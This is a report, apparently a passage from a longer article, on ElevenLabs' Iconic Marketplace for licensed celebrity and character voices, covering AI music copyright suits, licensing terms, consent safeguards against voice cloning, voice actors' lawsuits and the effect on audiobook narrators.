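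Two recent rulings favour rights holders. In September 2026 a US appeals court held that an AI company's copying of protected material for training was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). However, the case involved a legal research tool that competed with Thomson Reuters, and the ruling doesn't bind the Massachusetts court hearing Suno's case. Green's *Humans 1, AI 0* (2026) reports that Suno lost a case in Germany to GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters.

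Suno also faces newer lawsuits from the publisher Round Hill, from Jason Isbell and other musicians, and from the owners of the rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that the Presley and Eminem rights owners want hundreds of millions of dollars.

A settlement doesn't guarantee that musicians get paid, either. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner over the money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

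### ElevenLabs and the major labels

There is no known copyright suit against ElevenLabs over its music model. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s* describes two legal claims against the company, both about voices. By early December 2026 its position with the major labels looked quite different from its rivals':

| | Universal | Sony | Warner |
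|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Two lawsuits pending | Two lawsuits pending | Settled and licensed |
| Udio | Settled and licensed | Two lawsuits pending | Settled and licensed |
| ElevenLabs | Licensed for a separate platform | No known suit or licence | No known suit or licence |

The lack of a lawsuit is modest evidence for ElevenLabs' claim. The labels have sued other AI music companies, and they have had 16 months to examine Eleven Music's output. But they can't see its training data, and ElevenLabs blocks prompts that name artists or songs, which makes it harder to test whether the model was trained on a particular recording.

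ElevenLabs signed its first licensing agreement with a major label, a multi-year deal with Universal, on 10 September 2026. The two companies are developing a platform on which fans can remix and reinterpret songs by participating artists. ElevenLabs will keep the platform separate from its existing music products, so the deal is not evidence that Eleven Music was trained on Universal's catalogue. The companies have not disclosed how they will divide the money or whether Kobalt's most favoured nation clause applies.

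Universal presumably asked where the existing model's training music came from before it signed, and evidently found the answer acceptable, but a Universal licence doesn't prove that an AI company had the right to use the music in its earlier training. Universal also signed with Udio after suing it for copying Universal's recordings.

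## How the Iconic Marketplace licenses a famous voice

On the Iconic Marketplace, ElevenLabs arranges permission for one project at a time, whereas it licenses the music used to train its generator in bulk. A company that wants to use a famous voice has to ask the star or the rights holder, who can refuse. In the album's press release, ElevenLabs promoted this arrangement to artists as a new source of income.

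### One licence, step by step

A director who wanted Art Garfunkel's voice to narrate a documentary about New York in the 1960s would find him in the catalogue and submit a request describing the film, its purpose and its audience. She could do this without a studio's backing, because ElevenLabs accepts requests from independent creators as well as businesses and agencies. Garfunkel or his representative would then decide whether to go ahead. ElevenLabs says the decision depends on factors such as the project's content, its fit with the star's brand, and the star's availability. Although the voice needs no studio time, Garfunkel might want time to read the script.

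If he agrees, they draw up a contract that sets the permitted uses, territory, length and fee. A two-year licence for streaming in North America, for example, would not let her sell the film to a French broadcaster or reuse the narration in an advertisement. The director can then use ElevenLabs' software to turn her script into speech in his voice, adjust the delivery and try different versions. Some deals close quickly, but the company warns that those with high-profile talent can take several weeks or longer. Nearly everyone in the catalogue is high-profile, so she should probably expect the longer wait.

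PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices* compares the marketplace to a talent agency and reports that both sides must agree on terms before ElevenLabs generates any audio. The director therefore seems to commit before hearing the voice read her script.

ElevenLabs doesn't publish prices for these licences or disclose what share it keeps, so nobody outside the deals can check its promise of "fair compensation". It is also unclear whether Garfunkel would get to hear the finished narration. In the album's press release, ElevenLabs promised artists "creative control", but on the marketplace it offers customers "full creative control". If the director wanted Garfunkel to sound angry and he objected, the outcome would depend on a private contract.

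Project-by-project approval applies to commercial work. According to ElevenLabs, the voice of the British actor Michael Caine can also narrate books, articles and PDFs on its ElevenReader app. Caine agreed to that arrangement as a whole and presumably doesn't approve each text.

### Living voices and archive recordings

ElevenLabs made some of the marketplace's voices by cloning and others by imitating historical or archive audio, according to Weatherbed's *ElevenLabs’ new AI marketplace lets brands use famous voices for ads* (2025), an article in The Verge. PYMNTS distinguishes living people, whose voices the company clones, from historical figures, whose voices it reconstructs. But ElevenLabs also calls its version of Stan Lee's voice a "clone", although the comic-book writer died in 2018. It made that voice from professional recordings. The quality of the surviving audio probably affects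 the sound more than whether the speaker is alive. Being alive does matter for consent, because a living star can record new material, listen to the result and complain about it.

The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* lists Mark Twain, Thomas Edison and Alan Turing as people whose voices ElevenLabs recreated from archive recordings. Several recordings of Edison survive, but the claim is doubtful for Twain and Turing because there is no known surviving recording of either man speaking. ElevenLabs must have based those two voices on something else, perhaps an actor or a written description, so a customer who licensed "Twain" would have been paying for his name rather than a copy of his voice.

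In the United States, an estate's right to control the commercial use of a dead person's voice also depends on the state. It lasts 70 years after death in California and 100 in Indiana. Edison died in 1931, so his protection ended in California in 2001 but continues in Indiana until 2031. A company that advertises nationwide would still be wise to ask for permission. Agencies such as CMG Worldwide, which manages the rights of dead celebrities, bring many of these estates to the platform, according to ElevenLabs' *Announcing Partnership with Sir Michael Caine to Newly Launched Iconic Marketplace*.

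### How the roster changed

The marketplace opened with 28 voices, which Weatherbed listed in full. By 24 November 2026 it had 39, but all of the growth came from toys and games:

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All voices | 28 | 39 |
| Real people | 28 | 26 |
| Living people | 4 | 4 |
| Hasbro characters | 0 | 13 |
| Album contributors | Minnelli, Garfunkel | Garfunkel, Feinstein |

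ElevenLabs dropped 13 of the original voices and added 11, including Bing Crosby, Roger Moore, the Cuban singer Celia Cruz and the Brazilian newsreader Cid Moreira. PYMNTS still described Twain and Amelia Earhart as available in an article published after Lee joined in May 2026, so ElevenLabs may have removed them in the second half of the year.

Only four of the 26 people on the November 2026 list are alive: Garfunkel, Feinstein, Caine and David Hasselhoff. Somebody else gave permission for the other 22. Garfunkel and Feinstein, the album's two remaining representatives, are half of the marketplace's living stars, so they matter more to ElevenLabs' argument about consent than their number suggests.

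Of the 11 album contributors who were not on the launch list, Feinstein is the only one known to have joined. The other ten were still not listed in November 2026. Most of them may not be famous enough, since ElevenLabs picks the voices itself and directs "emerging voices" to its Voice Library, where people share clones of their own voices. When the marketplace opened, the library had more than 10,000 voices and had paid their owners over $11 million, an average of roughly $1,100 per voice. Popular voices presumably earned far more than the rest.

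The toy company Hasbro joined in June 2026. It set up a unit called Sixth Wall to license AI versions of its characters to other businesses, according to Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026). For example, Mr. Potato Head might greet shoppers or entertain callers on hold. Hasbro said it was not aiming the products at children under 13.

Hasbro holds the rights to these characters, but actors perform their voices. ElevenLabs and Hasbro built the voices from archives and new studio recordings. Some of the original actors returned, including Frank Welker, who has played the Transformers villain Megatron since 1984. Other actors created voices for the suspects in the board game Clue, who had no definitive ones. ElevenLabs says that Hasbro reviews every deal, but it doesn't say whether the actors do. Hasbro's unit pays its performers and uses only authorised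 recordings, according to Spielwarenmesse, the organiser of the Nuremberg toy fair. It isn't public whether Welker earns something each time a company licenses Megatron or only received a fee for his recordings.

### Whether singing or musical style is for sale

According to the album's press release, companies could request an artist's "voice, style, or musical identity". ElevenLabs used almost the same words in its blog post about the album. However, the marketplace offers text to speech. A customer can ask for Garfunkel to read a script, but there is no advertised way to have him sing, even though his catalogue entry praises his "angelic tenor". Crosby and Cruz, also famous mainly for singing, are offered as speakers too. Rights holders might agree to more in a private contract, but there is no public example.

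No company is known to have licensed Garfunkel's or Feinstein's voice through the marketplace. There may be unannounced deals, since advertisers don't always explain how they made an ad. A year after the launch, there is no public evidence that the marketplace has earned either singer any money.

ElevenLabs came closer to selling a style when it released two fine-tunes for its music generator alongside Stan Lee's voice. The fine-tunes, "Superhero Swells" and "Retro Hero Fanfare", make songs sound like the score of a superhero film. Lee wasn't a musician, so his "musical identity" is a mood that other people composed. Any ElevenLabs user can apply the fine-tunes without asking his estate. If the company offered Feinstein's style on the same terms, he couldn't veto individual projects that used it, as he can with projects that use his voice.

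Licensed singing may arrive first through Universal. ElevenLabs says the remix platform it is developing with the record company will include "personalized vocal experiences" with participating artists, but neither company has explained what that means.

### Michael Caine's *Odyssey*

The best-documented use of a marketplace voice is an audiobook of Homer's *Odyssey* that ElevenLabs released in June 2026, narrated by a clone of Caine's voice. The 13-hour recording also has 20 other AI voices, AI-generated music and sound effects. Four producers made it in six weeks, according to TheWrap. They used William Cullen Bryant's out-of-copyright translation from the 1870s. The Daily Beast's *Oscar Winner’s AI-Generated Voice Used for ‘The Odyssey’* reports that Caine, who was 93, consulted on the production and was paid. The amount is not public.

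The clone saved Caine a lot of work. Narrators often need about two hours in the studio for each finished hour, so reading the whole poem would have taken him around 26 hours. AI may not have saved the producers much time, because four people worked full-time for six weeks, a total of 24 weeks of labour. ElevenLabs probably saved more by not hiring 20 actors, a composer and musicians.

Unlike the director in the earlier example, ElevenLabs was the customer, middleman and producer at once, so it didn't have to find a budget for the software. It released the audiobook for free on its own app. Jack McDermott, its head of mobile marketing, told The New York Times that the company wanted to show "what's possible in the responsible use of AI voice". It also hoped to benefit from interest in Christopher Nolan's film of the same story, which was due in July. Much like the album, the audiobook is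 both a demonstration and an advertisement. It shows that Caine's clone can narrate a long book, but a free release is poor evidence that publishers would pay for one.

Dustin Blank, who runs ElevenLabs' partnerships, said that audiences would decide the future of such productions and that "no one's forcing this in our ears". That is fair to listeners, but a publisher can replace narrators before any listener gets a choice.

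### Cloning without permission

A stranger can't put Caine's voice on the marketplace, because ElevenLabs chooses the voices and deals with the stars or their representatives. Its ordinary cloning software has been much easier to misuse. The American consumer group Consumer Reports examined six companies' products in its 2025 report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and found that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

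ElevenLabs was among the four that only asked users to tick a box saying the speaker had agreed, NBC Miami reported. Anyone with an account could upload audio from a YouTube video and tick the box. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing audio from a computer. Descript did better by requiring the speaker to record a specific statement of consent, which is difficult to fake without first cloning the voice somewhere else.

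ElevenLabs has a stricter check for what it calls professional voice clones, which need more audio and sound more accurate. The speaker reads a short text aloud, and the company compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. Someone who had only old interviews with Caine would struggle to pass this check. Consumer Reports found the weakness in quick cloning from a short sample, and ElevenLabs may have tightened that process since the test.

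The company's watermark, which Sophia Noel described to NBC News as a "sonic fingerprint", is useful only after someone has made the audio. A licensed clone of Caine's voice and an unlicensed one made with the same software would presumably both carry the mark, so an investigator would need the customer's records to tell them apart. Cloning a voice also takes only 20 to 30 seconds of audio, according to PYMNTS, which cites the World Economic Forum.

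A customer on the marketplace is therefore mainly buying permission, since a similar voice is easy to make without it. ElevenLabs similarly warns customers that unlicensed celebrity voices carry legal risk. That warning works well with advertisers, who have money and reputations to lose, but does little to stop an anonymous scammer. A public register of people's wishes might help those who never join a marketplace. An organisation co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett launched the Human Consent Registry, one such register, in June 2026, but there was no clear way to enforce it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Odyssey,’ One of the World’s Oldest Stories, Gets a Modern Spin*.

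### Voice actors' lawsuits and the union

In August 2024 two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it had cloned their voices without consent or payment to make "Bella" and "Adam", two voices that it let customers use for free (Pappas, 2024, *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*). The parties settled on confidential terms in August 2025, three months before the marketplace opened, so no court ruled on the narrators' claims.

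A second lawsuit, *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (Loevy, 2026), describes the settlement. The law firm Loevy brought the suit for a group of Illinois plaintiffs. *Google, Meta Hit With Suits Over Use Of Voices For AI* (Lidgett, 2026) reported that journalists and voice actors filed proposed class actions in May 2026 against ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia over the use of their voices to train AI models. The class actions are "proposed" because a judge has yet to decide whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone in their position.

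The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to get written consent before they collect a person's voiceprint. The case may depend largely on what counts as a voiceprint. The plaintiffs quote a passage about forming "a distinct voice model" of a speaker's "vocal traits" and treat it as an admission by ElevenLabs. The phrase describes cloning well, since the software has to capture one particular person's voice. It less clearly describes training a general speech model, which may learn from thousands of speakers without storing a usable profile of each.

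Voice cloning usually adapts a general speech model that was trained on other people's recordings. Caine can consent to the use of his own voice, but not to the use of theirs. If the plaintiffs' allegations are true, even a fully licensed Caine narration from the marketplace depends partly on voices that ElevenLabs used without permission.

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, accepts voice licensing but wants performers to have informed consent, compensation and control. It has recognised companies that agree to its rules, such as Ethovox, a voice-model company that voice actors own and manage. Narrativ, where brands make audio advertisements with AI voices, is more similar to the Iconic Marketplace. SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads* presents the union's agreement with Narrativ as a "safe option" for members who want to license their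 voices.

There is no known agreement of this kind between the union and ElevenLabs. The marketplace also promises consent and payment, but each star or estate has to negotiate the details. Caine has the fame and agents to get good terms that way, but a little-known narrator has much less bargaining power and gains more from terms a union negotiates for everyone.

### Competition from licensed stars

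Even a perfect contract for Caine would not help narrators who lose work to his clone. Edoardo Ballerini, an audiobook narrator, told The New York Times that publishers would license celebrity voices for "more and more projects", leaving fewer opportunities for everyone else. Until now, a star's time has limited how many books he could record. Caine's clone could record 50 audiobooks a year, which he could hardly have done himself at 93.

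The marketplace's procedure may slow this down. A publisher with a small budget is unlikely to wait weeks for a star's approval and then pay the star's fee to narrate a gardening manual. Ordinary narrators probably have more to fear from cheap, anonymous AI voices, which need no negotiation. At the marketplace's launch, Caine said the technology was "not about replacing voices". But for *The Odyssey*, ElevenLabs paid him for a narration he didn't have to record and used AI for 20 other voices that working actors could have supplied.
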